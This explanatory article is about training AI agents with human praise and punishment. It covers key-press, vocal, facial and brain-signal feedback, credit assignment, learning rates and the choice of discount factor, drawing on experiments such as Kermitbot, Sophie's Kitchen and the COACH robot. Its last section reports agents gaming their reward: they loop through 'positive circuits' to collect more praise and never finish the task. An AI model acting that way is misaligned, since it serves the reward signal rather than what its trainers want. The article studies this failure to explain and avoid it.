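# Training AI agents with human praise and punishment

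## What it means to train an agent by praise and punishment

In training by praise and punishment, a person (the trainer) watches a robot or computer program (the agent) act and responds with approval, disapproval or silence. These responses are evaluative feedback, which signals how good or bad the behaviour was but does not show what to do instead. The agent adjusts its behaviour based on this feedback, so the trainer does not need to program it or perform the task.

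*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes an experiment in which people trained "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog, to find water in a maze of 30 cells. Knox and Stone recruited the trainers through an online marketplace for small jobs, and the trainers taught the frog in their web browsers. The frog moved up, down, left or right about every 0.8 seconds, and stayed where it was if it tried to move into a wall. Trainers could not steer the frog, but they could press the slash key to reward it, which made the screen flash blue, or "z" to punish it, which made the screen flash red. Several quick presses sent a stronger signal than one. Each press became +1 or −1, though the researchers did not tell the trainers this. They also let the trainers decide what to reward or punish. A trainer might reward every move she would have made herself, or reward the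 frog only when it reached the water. Knox and Stone call this kind of teaching interactive shaping.

### The terms, in Kermitbot's maze

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn from reward. A state is the situation in which the agent has to act. For Kermitbot, the state is the cell where the frog stands, and an action is one of the four moves. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(s,a) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s.

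Reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. Task reward is a number that a program computes from the state of the task, for instance −1 for every move that fails to reach the water and 0 for the move that reaches it. Human reward comes from the trainer's key presses. In artificial intelligence, rewards can be negative, so a press of "z" is a reward of −1.

When an agent adds up reward over time, the discount factor, γ, sets how much later reward counts. It is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ to the power t. The shortest route from Kermitbot's starting cell to the water takes 19 moves. Seen from the start, a reward for the last move keeps 83% of its value if γ is 0.99 and 15% if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0, the agent is a myopic learner, which considers only the feedback it expects for its next action.

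The action value Q is the discounted sum of reward that the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, write it as

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ Pr(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where R(s,a) is the immediate reward, Pr(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all the states that could follow. V is the state value, the reward that the agent can expect from a state when its policy picks the first action too. It is therefore the average of the Q values in that state, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. The advantage, A = Q − V, measures how much better an action is than the agent's current average behaviour in the same state.

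With the task reward above and γ set to 1, a frog that already follows the shortest route collects −1 eighteen times and then 0, so V at the start is −18. If its first move is into a wall, it receives −1 and stays where it was, so Q for that move is −19. The advantage is −1, the reward lost by wasting one move. A myopic learner couldn't use this reward to tell the wall from the correct move, because both bring an immediate −1. It could learn the route from a trainer who praises correct moves and scolds wrong ones as they happen. Knox and Stone point out that such a trainer has to micromanage, since the agent learns which move to make in each place but not where the moves are supposed to lead.

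### Reinforcement, shaping and "reward shaping"

Several of these words come from the study of animal learning, where they have narrower meanings. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent, and punishment is any consequence that makes it less frequent. Both are defined by their effect, whatever the trainer intended, so a press of "z" is punishment in this sense only if the frog then does less of what it was doing. Shaping means reinforcing closer and closer approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants, as when a rat gets food first for facing a lever, then for approaching it, and finally only for pressing it. Extinction is the weakening of a learned behaviour that is no longer reinforced, as when a dog gradually stops sitting because it no longer gets biscuits for it.

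In machine learning, "reward shaping" means adding an extra term F to the task reward R, as Bahrpeyma (2026) defines it in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent trains on R + F, but its designers still judge it on R alone. The extra term helps when task reward is rare. A frog rewarded only at the water might wander for a long time before it learned anything, and a small bonus for each step closer would guide it. A program can compute the bonus, so no person needs to watch. If F equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a fixed score for each state (nearness to the water, say), then under standard assumptions a policy that is best for R + F is guaranteed to be best for R too. A trainer's key presses don't come with this guarantee, and in Kermitbot's maze there was no R for them to supplement, since the trainer was the frog's only source of reward.

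Researchers use the term "shaping" loosely. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) includes under reward shaping some methods that replace task reward entirely with human reward, which Bahrpeyma's definition excludes. Najar and Chetouani use "shaping" even more broadly, for any way of incorporating human advice into learning.

### From Turing's machine to robots

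The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a machine with two inputs for outside interference, one for "pleasure" or "reward" and one for "pain" or "punishment". According to Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, the machine begins with a table of behaviour full of gaps. When it meets a gap, it fills in a random entry and marks it as tentative. Pain cancels all the tentative entries, and pleasure makes them permanent. Turing wrote in 1950 that he had taught such a "child-machine" a few things, but the 1948 report did not appear in print until 1968. In the 1990s, Dorigo and Colombetti trained robots with immediate reinforcement for each action, and Najar and Chetouani count this among the earliest work to set the discount factor to zero for such signals. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*,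 describes a 1999 museum guide robot that used the number of people present as its learning signal. By 2001, Isbell and colleagues had used human reward to train Cobot, a software character in a text-based virtual world.

### Other ways for a person to teach

Evaluative feedback is one of several teaching signals. In a demonstration, the teacher carries out the task and the agent imitates. Kermitbot's trainers drove the frog to the water three times with the arrow keys, but they did this to get to know the game, and the frog learned nothing from it. An instruction, such as "go left", names an action before the agent acts. A correction comes afterwards and names the action the agent should have taken. In Broekens's example of a robot looking for food, smiling after the robot takes the correct turn is feedback, while proposing a turn before it chooses is guidance.

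Some of these signals convey much more information than others. When the frog has four possible moves and one of them is right, an instruction or a correction identifies the right move at once, while a press of "z" rules out one move and leaves three. But evaluative feedback requires little from the trainer. The same two keys work for any task, and, as Zhang and colleagues note, the trainer has to be able to judge the behaviour but need not be an expert at producing it. Knox and Stone speculate that it also takes less mental effort than demonstration.

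Pairwise comparison is harder to classify. The trainer watches two short stretches of behaviour, often only a second or two long, and picks the better one. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for tasks such as controlling a simulated body with many joints, where people find it hard to tell whether any single movement is good. Najar and Chetouani class such preferences as a form of evaluative feedback, while Zhang and colleagues treat them separately. Separating them seems better, because a comparison ranks two behaviours without showing whether either is acceptable. If two frogs both walk into walls, the trainer still picks one as better, whereas a trainer with Kermitbot's keys would press "z" for both.

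Broekens reports that people teaching a robot mix verdicts on what it has done with signals about what it should do next and attempts to direct its attention. A press of the slash key as the frog turns down a corridor could mean "good turn" or "keep going". Broekens concludes that a program cannot simply treat human feedback as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### What "good" is taken to mean

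Suppose the trainer did mean "good turn". The program receives the number +1, and its designer must have decided beforehand what that number represents. The main methods of learning from evaluative feedback differ in this choice.

An agent can interpret a trainer's feedback in several ways. It can treat the feedback as task reward and look for the policy that earns the most over time. It can also use the feedback to learn to predict how the trainer would respond to each action, then take the action with the best predicted response, as in TAMER, a framework from 2009. In policy shaping, the agent treats praise as evidence, possibly mistaken, that the action was right. COACH, an algorithm from 2017, treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it is than what the agent usually does in that situation.

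With an ideal trainer the choice would matter less. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, a paper of 2021, 

works through such a case. In that paper's example the trainer gives 1 for every action that matches the behaviour she wants and 0 for every other. In a task that never ends, an agent that always matches collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 10 when γ is 0.9, and each wrong action removes a term from the sum. An agent that sets out to collect as much as possible therefore ends up doing exactly what the trainer wants.

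Real trainers are less consistent. Someone who has praised the same turn ten times may well say nothing the eleventh time. If the program counts silence as zero, an agent that collects reward lowers its estimate of the turn's value, and an agent that forecasts approval lowers its forecast. An agent that gathers evidence still counts the ten earlier presses in the turn's favour. An agent that compares treats the silence as a sign that the turn was about as good as its usual behaviour, which by now is true.

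Early systems mostly gave the trainer control of the reward signal and left the learning algorithm unchanged. This approach assumes that reward from a person is compatible with the reward such algorithms are designed for. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal questioned that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) and studied how people taught a simulated robot. Zhang and colleagues describe 2017 tests in which MacGlashan and colleagues gave several algorithms different kinds of computer-generated feedback. Whether an algorithm converged depended critically on whether it received the kind of feedback it was designed for.

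Knox and Stone explain the underlying difficulty by distinguishing two objectives. The learning objective is whatever the agent computes from the key presses and tries to maximise. The task objective is what the trainer wants, here a frog that gets to the water quickly, and the agent can learn about it only from the key presses. An agent can do very well on the learning objective while doing badly on the task objective.

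## Turning praise, scolding and attention into a training signal

A device detects the trainer's reaction, a program turns it into a number and decides which action it was about, and a learning rule uses that number to change the agent's estimates or policy. An error at an early step carries through to the later ones. If a camera system misclassifies a smile as a scowl, for example, the agent receives a punishment it can't distinguish from a real one.

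### Keys, buttons and sliders

Key presses need the least interpretation. Knox and Stone point out that even with Kermitbot's two keys, the trainer could vary her feedback by choosing when and how fast to press. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had people train a virtual dog with a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with labels for praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock, and "do nothing" at zero. To train a real robot, they used a games controller with buttons worth +1, +4 and −1.

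A finer rating scale does not necessarily carry more information. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues argue in *DQN-TAMER* (2018) that people find fine-grained scores difficult to give, because doing so requires understanding the task well and rating the behaviour objectively. *DQN-TAMER* therefore limits the trainer to +1 and −1. A slider also takes time to set, which hardly matters for a dog that takes one step per rating but does for MacGlashan's robot, which chose a new action about 30 times a second.

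### Tone of voice and choice of words

Speaking leaves a trainer's hands free, but a program then has to convert her speech into a number. The simplest way is to use a word list. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain et al., 2024) mentions an earlier system with a vocabulary of 250 words, some of which had fixed rewards, such as +50 for "excellent" and −50 for "terrible". A list like this ignores how the trainer says the word.

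Kismet, an expressive robot with movable ears, eyebrows and lips, classified speech by its melody and ignored the words. *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes the software, which drew on Fernald's research into how mothers talk to infants who don't yet understand language. Approval ("Good girl!") has an exaggerated rise and fall in pitch, while prohibition is low, loud and clipped. Mothers use rising pitch to get a child's attention and falling pitch to soothe. The software measured the pitch and energy of each utterance and compared them with statistical models of these four kinds of speech and of neutral speech. Breazeal and Aryananda built the models from 726 recordings of two women who often acted as Kismet's caregivers. They also made Kismet look like a very young creature, partly so that people would exaggerate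 their tone as they do with babies.

Mistaking a prohibition for praise does more harm than mistaking it for neutral speech, because the robot learns the opposite of what the trainer meant instead of learning nothing. Breazeal and Aryananda therefore wanted the recogniser to err towards neutral. For comparison, they put the state of the art in sorting speech into five emotions at about 80% correct. Kismet also showed its interpretation on its face, so a person could see that a scolding had not registered and repeat it. The recogniser fed into Kismet's model of emotion, and learning from praise was still only planned, so the results don't show how recognition errors affect what a robot learns.

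Twenty-two years later, Knierim and colleagues tested whether tone gives a program any information beyond the word itself. Fourteen people taught an on-screen robot to bring a nut to a squirrel without hitting bombs, using only the words "yes" and "no". The researchers told them that the robot would respond to how they spoke, but a second participant, who knew nothing about the task, was listening to them and steering the robot with the arrow keys. Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" significantly more loudly than "yes". A program that treated loudness as the strength of the feedback would therefore give scolding more weight than praise.

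It is less clear that loudness indicates how good or bad a move was. Knierim and colleagues compared loudness with the quality of each move, computed from the task's own rewards, and found a significant correlation for only three of the 14 teachers and none across the group. They then used recordings of four sessions to train a TAMER agent, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback. For three of the four trainers, the agent chose more correct moves when they scaled each "yes" and "no" by tone of voice than when they used the words alone. The average difference across all four was not statistically significant, and the trainers could not adapt to the agent because it learned from recordings.

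Whole sentences are harder to score than single words. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, asked five people to explain aloud how to play the video game Mario Bros. They ran each sentence through a sentiment classifier, a program trained on film reviews to tell favourable language from unfavourable. The agent was to treat a positive or neutral sentence as advice to follow and a negative one as a warning about what to avoid. These explanations were instruction, not evaluative feedback, but a system for spoken praise would also have to turn words into a positive or negative signal.

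When people explained the game freely, the classifier got about 86% of positive and neutral sentences right, but only 47% of the sentences it marked as negative were warnings. When the researchers asked for one recommended action per object, that share fell to 16%. People often justify good advice with what it prevents, as in "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life". With a correction for this error, the filter reached about 85% accuracy. However, Krening and colleagues trained their agents on answers to a written survey, so they did not measure how the remaining errors would affect learning. The agents followed each piece of advice a set number of times and then relied on the game's rewards, which gave them some protection. They recovered even from advice that one of the researchers had designed to be bad.

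### Faces

Arakawa and colleagues trained a small robot car to get through a physical maze, using its trainer's facial expressions as feedback. A neural network sorted camera images into eight expressions. "Happy" counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car learned the maze anyway. They present this as a demonstration and give no figures for how much the misreadings slowed learning.

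If the errors are random, the car could still learn because they weaken the signal without changing its sign. A long series of smiles would reach it as 85% rewards and 15% punishments, which average 0.7 instead of 1. Random errors average out over many reactions, but systematic ones don't. For example, a trainer whose face looks angry when she concentrates would punish the car for the moves she watched most closely. The car also learns from task reward. Its learning method, DQN-TAMER, combines a model of the trainer's feedback with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values from that reward.

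The people who trained the car knew they were teaching with their faces, as did those in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used facial expressions to train a TAMER agent. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues wanted to use the reactions people have even when they aren't trying to teach. This is difficult because the same expression can mean different things. They note that a smile might express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

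The researchers had a program learn how people's faces react to good and bad events. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. The researchers told them that their reactions were being recorded for research and did not ask them to teach. A neural network then learned to predict which event had occurred from the viewers' facial muscle movements, nods and head shakes in video from around that moment. It received no information about the taxi's surroundings, so the researchers could apply it to other tasks.

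Even people found these faces hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings beside a version of the game with the objects disguised, and tried to work out from the reactions which kind of object was worth most and which least. Five did better than chance on average, but only one result was statistically significant. The network also did better than chance on episodes it had not trained on, though these came from the same 17 people as the training episodes.

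Cui and colleagues then tested the network live with ten new viewers. The taxi used their reactions to estimate the reward for each kind of object, and changed its route accordingly. It earned more than a randomly moving taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up favouring a set of rewards that would lead to the best behaviour. Random movement is easy to beat, though, and the taxi had only a few possible sets of rewards to consider.

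The network also transferred to a robot arm that sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original viewers watched the arm, and the researchers averaged the network's scores over all of them to rank eight sequences of movements. The ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the experiment, people sat in an isolated room and watched the agent, but a household robot would usually have only one person's face to go on, and that person might be reacting to something else. Broekens says one difficulty of using feedback in real time is working out whether a reaction is meant for the robot.

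### Brain signals

A system may be able to record the brain's response directly instead of reading the person's face. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, call such signals intrinsic feedback, since the person doesn't have to do anything to produce them. The usual instrument is the electroencephalograph (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone makes a mistake, or sees another person or a machine make one, the recording shows a negative peak about 200 to 250 milliseconds later. A program that detects this peak can treat it as a punishment for what the agent just did.

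Because the response follows the event at a fairly regular interval, it should be easier to match to an action than a key press is, but it is hard to detect. Poole and Lee's clear curve averages 185 trials from one person, whereas an agent learning in real time would have to classify a single noisy response. Other brain activity overlaps with the error signal, including a positive peak at about 300 milliseconds that is larger for rarer events. If a robot did something unexpected but clever, the program would have to distinguish the viewer's surprise from disapproval. The error signal also has no equivalent of the reward key, since its absence could mean that the viewer approves or isn't looking.

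### Engagement as a reward

Some systems reward the robot when people pay attention to it, rather than when they approve of it, as the museum guide robot did in 1999. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) compared signals of this kind with users' own ratings. For 12 days, Sota, a 28-centimetre humanoid robot, gave directions and chatted with visitors next to the floor map in a Japanese shopping mall. Over more than 1,400 encounters, it tried six ways of speaking, each combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

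The robot chose a way of speaking by Thompson sampling. For each one, it kept a range of plausible success rates and narrowed that range as evidence came in. Before each conversation, it drew one rate at random from each range and used the way of speaking with the highest draw. It therefore often used those that had worked well, but still occasionally tried those it had hardly used. Song and colleagues ran this procedure separately with three definitions of success.

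| What counted as success | Who judged it | Chosen most often | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 | The visitor | Normal speed, detailed (50.0% of conversations) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| The conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks | Three of the researchers | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| The visitor and robot each spoke at least twice | Three of the researchers | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

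The results depend on how success is defined. Fast, detailed speech had the highest success rate at keeping people talking, but it never led to a goodbye or thanks in the test that counted those as success, though the robot tried it only eight times there. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers give people more to respond to, which makes a clean ending less likely. Some of the other differences are too small to rely on. Slow, concise speech kept 59.6% of conversations going, almost the same as fast, detailed speech. The three tests also ran at different times or on different floors, so each robot met different visitors.

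The researchers watched the conversations on a video feed and decided by majority vote whether each had ended politely or gone on long enough. A robot that had to detect goodbyes itself would add recognition errors to the differences in the table.

### Deciding which action the feedback was about

After a program turns feedback into a number, it needs to work out which action the feedback was for. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's feedback at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would take another six to 24 actions before the feedback arrived. Recognition software can add more delay. Breazeal and Aryananda warn that if a robot takes too long to process a voice, praise can reinforce the wrong action.

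Arakawa and colleagues used a simulated trainer to test how ignoring feedback delays affects learning. In an 8-by-8 maze, the trainer rewarded moves that brought the agent closer to the goal and punished all others. When feedback was immediate, an agent that added it to the task reward learned faster than an agent with task reward alone. The researchers then delivered 30% of the feedback on time, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. The agent that added feedback to the task reward now credited 70% of it to the wrong step and did no better than the agent with task reward alone. DQN-TAMER, which spread each piece of feedback equally over the last three steps, still did best, even though the three delays were not equally likely.

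Spreading feedback in this way is a form of credit assignment, and TAMER agents use a more precise version of it. The designer chooses a probability density f(x), which describes how likely the trainer is to respond x seconds after the event. When a press arrives, the share that goes to a past action is the probability that the delay falls within the period of that action:

share = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the action ended to the time since it began.

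For any one press, the shares add up to 1.

Suppose an agent acts every 0.2 seconds, and its designer assumes that all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely. The trainer presses the reward key once, just as an action ends. That action gets nothing, since it began only 0.2 seconds ago and she could not yet have reacted to it. The three actions before it cover the periods from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8 seconds ago. Each period makes up a third of the range of possible delays, so each action receives a third of the +1. If the agent's estimate for each action was 0 and the learning rate is 0.2, the new estimate is

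0 + 0.2 × (1/3 − 0) ≈ 0.067.

If she presses halfway through an action instead, four earlier actions share the reward, in the proportions 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

The trainer probably had only one of these actions in mind, so the agent wrongly credits the others. Repetition helps if the neighbouring actions vary, because the action she means to praise gets a share of the credit every time, while any other action gets a share only when it occurs nearby. If the agent always performs the same sequence, it cannot separate the good action from its neighbours.

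This is less of a problem in slower tasks. Kermitbot moved every 0.8 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed a feedback delay of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. If a trainer pressed the key 0.2 seconds after Kermitbot started a new move, 20% of the reward went to that move and 80% to the one before. If presses came at random moments, about seven in ten would go entirely to a single move. The program used a move's total reward to update its estimates once the move was too old to receive any more credit.

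Eligibility traces take a different approach to the same problem. Every action leaves a trace that starts at full strength and shrinks by a factor λ (lambda) with each further step. When feedback arrives, each past action is strengthened or weakened according to what remains of its trace. MacGlashan and colleagues store all the traces in one list of numbers, e, with an entry for every adjustable parameter θ of the policy π. At each step the program computes

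e ← λe + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)  
θ ← θ + α f e,

where f is the feedback and α the learning rate. The gradient ∇π(s,a) indicates how to change the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. To allow for reaction time, s and a come from a fixed number of steps in the past.

On MacGlashan's robot the delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, and for ordinary presses the credit was multiplied by λ = 0.95 for each step further back. The six latest actions therefore received nothing, the one before them received full credit, and an action about 0.45 seconds earlier still received half. The total credit for a single press can reach 20 times the value of the press, whereas TAMER would have divided that value among about 18 actions, giving each roughly an eighteenth. A slowly fading trace lets the trainer reward a long sequence at once, but it also rewards anything irrelevant the robot did along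 the way. COACH, the algorithm on this robot, keeps several traces that fade at different rates, and the trainer chooses which one her feedback uses.

### How far one reaction moves the agent

In the worked example, the estimate moved a fifth of the way towards the feedback that the action had received. The general rule is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (feedback received − old estimate).

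If the trainer presses three times quickly and every press falls on the same three actions, each action gets 3 × 1/3 = 1, and the estimate moves from 0 to 0.2 instead of 0.067. With single presses on separate occasions, the estimate goes from 0.067 to 0.12 and then to 0.163, and it keeps rising but never gets past a third. The speed of pressing therefore sets the value that the estimate approaches, and each further occasion brings it closer to that value.

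The same rule gives recent feedback more weight. With a learning rate of 0.2, each update keeps 80% of the old estimate, so after ten more updates a piece of feedback has about 11% of its original influence. Knox and Stone want this because they expect trainers' standards to change during a session. In their maze, the frog's estimates also moved gradually towards zero on steps without a press.

Praise can therefore make an agent less likely to repeat an action. Suppose rapid pressing has raised an estimate to 0.9. If the trainer approves of the action again but presses only once, giving it a third of a point, the estimate falls to about 0.79. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on their robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed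 still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. With COACH, a reward for staying always makes staying more likely, because COACH multiplies its update step by the feedback instead of moving an estimate towards it.

Sota's program automatically made smaller changes to its estimates over time. It counted successes and failures for each way of speaking, starting with the results of a few trial conversations. With one success and one failure, the estimated success rate would be 50%, and another success would raise it to 67%. With 50 successes and 50 failures, one more success would raise it only to 50.5%. Song and colleagues describe an optional setting that makes old results fade, which would suit a mall where the visitors change during the day, but they left it switched off.

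In each of these cases a strong reaction changes the feedback, while the learning rate follows a rule that the designer fixed in advance. A social signal could instead set the learning rate, which can give a different result. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 and the trainer says "yes" with great emphasis. If emphasis doubles the feedback from 1 to 2, a learning rate of 0.2 takes the estimate to 0.8, and with repetition it would approach 2. If emphasis doubles the learning rate to 0.4 and leaves the feedback at 1, the estimate goes to 0.7 and can never exceed 1. The agent then learns faster, but the value it is learning stays the same. The two options are equivalent in COACH's update, which depends only on the product of feedback and learning rate. A reward of +4 moves the policy as far as a reward of +1 would with four times the learning rate, if both use the same trace.

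There is little evidence on whether a separate signal for the learning rate would help. DQN-TAMER changes the weight of the trainer's feedback during training, but this weight affects the choice of actions, not the size of updates, and it shrinks by 0.01% at every step whatever the trainer does. Knierim and colleagues used tone of voice to scale the feedback itself. Breazeal and Aryananda came closest. They wanted caregivers to use attention bids to tell the robot Kismet that an event was important without calling it good or bad, but they had not yet built the learning system that would use these bids. A direct test would have to keep the feedback the same and let the trainer's voice or face change only the learning rate.

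## Why maximising a trainer's praise can teach the wrong behaviour

Once a program has turned a trainer's reaction into a number and matched it to an action, the simplest approach is to use that number in place of the task reward. The agent then looks for the behaviour that earns the most praise over time, but it can often earn more praise by repeating part of a task than by finishing it.

### Praise in an ordinary learning algorithm

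Q-learning is a standard algorithm that researchers have used in this way. The agent keeps an estimate of the action value Q for every action in every state. After each action it computes

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where r is the reward it has just received, α is the learning rate, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the actions it could take next. The formula is the same whether r comes from a program or from a person pressing a key.

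Suppose α is 0.3, γ is 0.75 and every estimate starts at 0. A robot picks up an egg and gets no reaction. It then adds the egg to a bowl, and the trainer gives +1. The estimate for adding the egg rises to 0.3. The next time the robot picks up the egg, the estimate for picking it up rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, although nobody praised that action. Because praise spreads back to earlier actions, the trainer doesn't need to reward every step. But it also spreads to any action that returns the agent to a place where it can earn the same praise again.

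Consider a task with two places, A and B, and a goal that the agent can reach only from B. The trainer gives +1 when the agent moves from A to B, −0.5 when it moves back to A, and +10 when it moves from B to the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task, and reward from later episodes doesn't count towards this one. With γ = 0.99, going straight from A to the goal is worth

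1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

The agent could instead go back and forth between A and B for ever. Each round earns 1, then −0.5 one step later, and after two steps the agent is at A again. If V is the value of doing this from A, then V = 1 − 0.5γ + γ²V, which gives

V = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²) = 0.505 / 0.0199 ≈ 25.4.

With a discount factor γ of 0.7, looping is worth about 1.3 and finishing is worth 8, so the agent goes to the goal. It starts to prefer looping when γ reaches about 0.976. With γ = 1, the value of the loop is infinite and no finite reward at the goal can exceed it, so an agent that maximises reward will never finish.

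This trainer acted reasonably. In 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* called the difficulty the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that returns to its starting state with a net gain in human reward. The trainer could break this one by scolding the move back at −0.8, or by giving about 25 at the goal, but to work that out she would need to know that the agent was adding up her reactions and how heavily it discounted them. A programmed bonus can avoid the problem automatically if it equals the change in a fixed score for nearness to the goal. Without discounting, a move away then loses exactly what the move closer gained, so the bonuses around any loop add up to zero.

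### Trainers praise more than they scold

A small surplus of praise somewhere in the task is enough to create a positive circuit, and trainers tend to give that surplus. Some of the earliest evidence comes from Sophie's Kitchen, a game in which Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It used Q-learning with the same α and γ as in the egg example, and the kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Trainers dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, with values from −1 to +1.

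On average, 69.8% of a trainer's messages were positive. Knox and Stone, citing a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, report that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot usually performs worst, so the robot's improvement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Several trainers said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that scolding may have seemed pointless, because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it immediately. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

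Knox and Stone found the same bias toward praise in their own records of 27 people who had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. Praise outweighed punishment for 45 of the 46 trainers, and the other gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines in a game, yet their trainers still gave them more praise than punishment.

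Sophie's trainers also used reward to tell the robot what to do next. They could click on an object to attach a message to it, which the instructions described as feedback. For eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of these messages concerned the object the robot had just used. Fifteen rewarded the empty bowl or tray on the shelf before the robot had done anything with it, apparently to mean "pick this up". The learning algorithm ignored the choice of object and treated the message like any other reward. If the robot had just put down the spoon, rewarding the bowl made it more likely to put down the spoon again.

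### Testing different discount factors

If positive circuits are common, an agent that looks far ahead should learn badly from people, and one that looks only a little way ahead should do better. Earlier researchers had apparently settled on short horizons without discussing why. In their later article, Knox and Stone note that γ is rarely below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward. In six earlier projects with human reward, it was 0.7, 0.75 (twice), 0.9 (twice) and 0.99. Even the agent with a γ of 0.99 had a short horizon in practice, because it acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

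Knox and Stone first tested the idea using feedback from the 19 people who had trained the car, which has to drive back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. From each person's feedback, the researchers had built an approval model, a learned function that predicts the trainer's feedback on an action in a given state. They then used each model as the reward for new agents, with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps, and the researchers scored the last 500 attempts.

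With γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible score because the car never reached the top in time. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them produced that score. The agents had still learned from the models, since for every trainer the car collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents at γ = 1 typically drove well for a while, then got worse as they learned which behaviour earned more predicted praise. Knox and Stone watched five of these agents, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

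These 19 people had trained a myopic learner, so they may have given feedback that suited it. For a fairer test, Knox and Stone set the discount factor, γ, before people trained Kermitbot, the simulated frog. They randomly assigned trainers to γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and analysed the results from 42 of them. A session ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

The frog learned by an algorithm called VI-TAMER. One part of it kept updating an approval model from the trainer's key presses. Another part knew the map of the maze and used value iteration, which computes

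V(s) ← max [R̂(s,a) + γ V(s′)]

for each cell in turn, where R̂ is the approval model's prediction and the maximum is over the four moves. The program went through all 30 cells about 40 times between one move and the next. The frog was therefore close to the best possible behaviour for the praise it expected, and Knox and Stone could blame any failure on the objective and not on slow learning.

The frogs did worse as γ rose. Significantly more frogs reached the water all five times at γ = 0 than at 0.9 or 1, though the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. After training, 35 of the 42 approval models (83%) contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who punished more than they rewarded, half had created one.

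The balance of reward and punishment explains which trainers succeeded. At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more reward than punishment. At 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment, and the frogs that never reached the water were those whose trainers had been most generous with reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group noticed that the frog hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. This makes sense for an agent that adds up reward, because if it is punished in every cell, ending the episode stops the punishment.

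A designer could exploit this by making all human reward negative, but Knox and Stone reject the idea because it works only if every ending is good. If the maze also had a pit that ended the episode, a frog that received only punishment would head for whichever ending was closer.

### Letting the task continue

Ending the episode at the goal in effect penalises success, because the agent can then earn no more praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by making the task a continuing one. When the frog reached the water, the program returned it to the start and treated this move as an ordinary step, so that later praise still counted. Knox and Stone first reported this experiment in 2013, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*.

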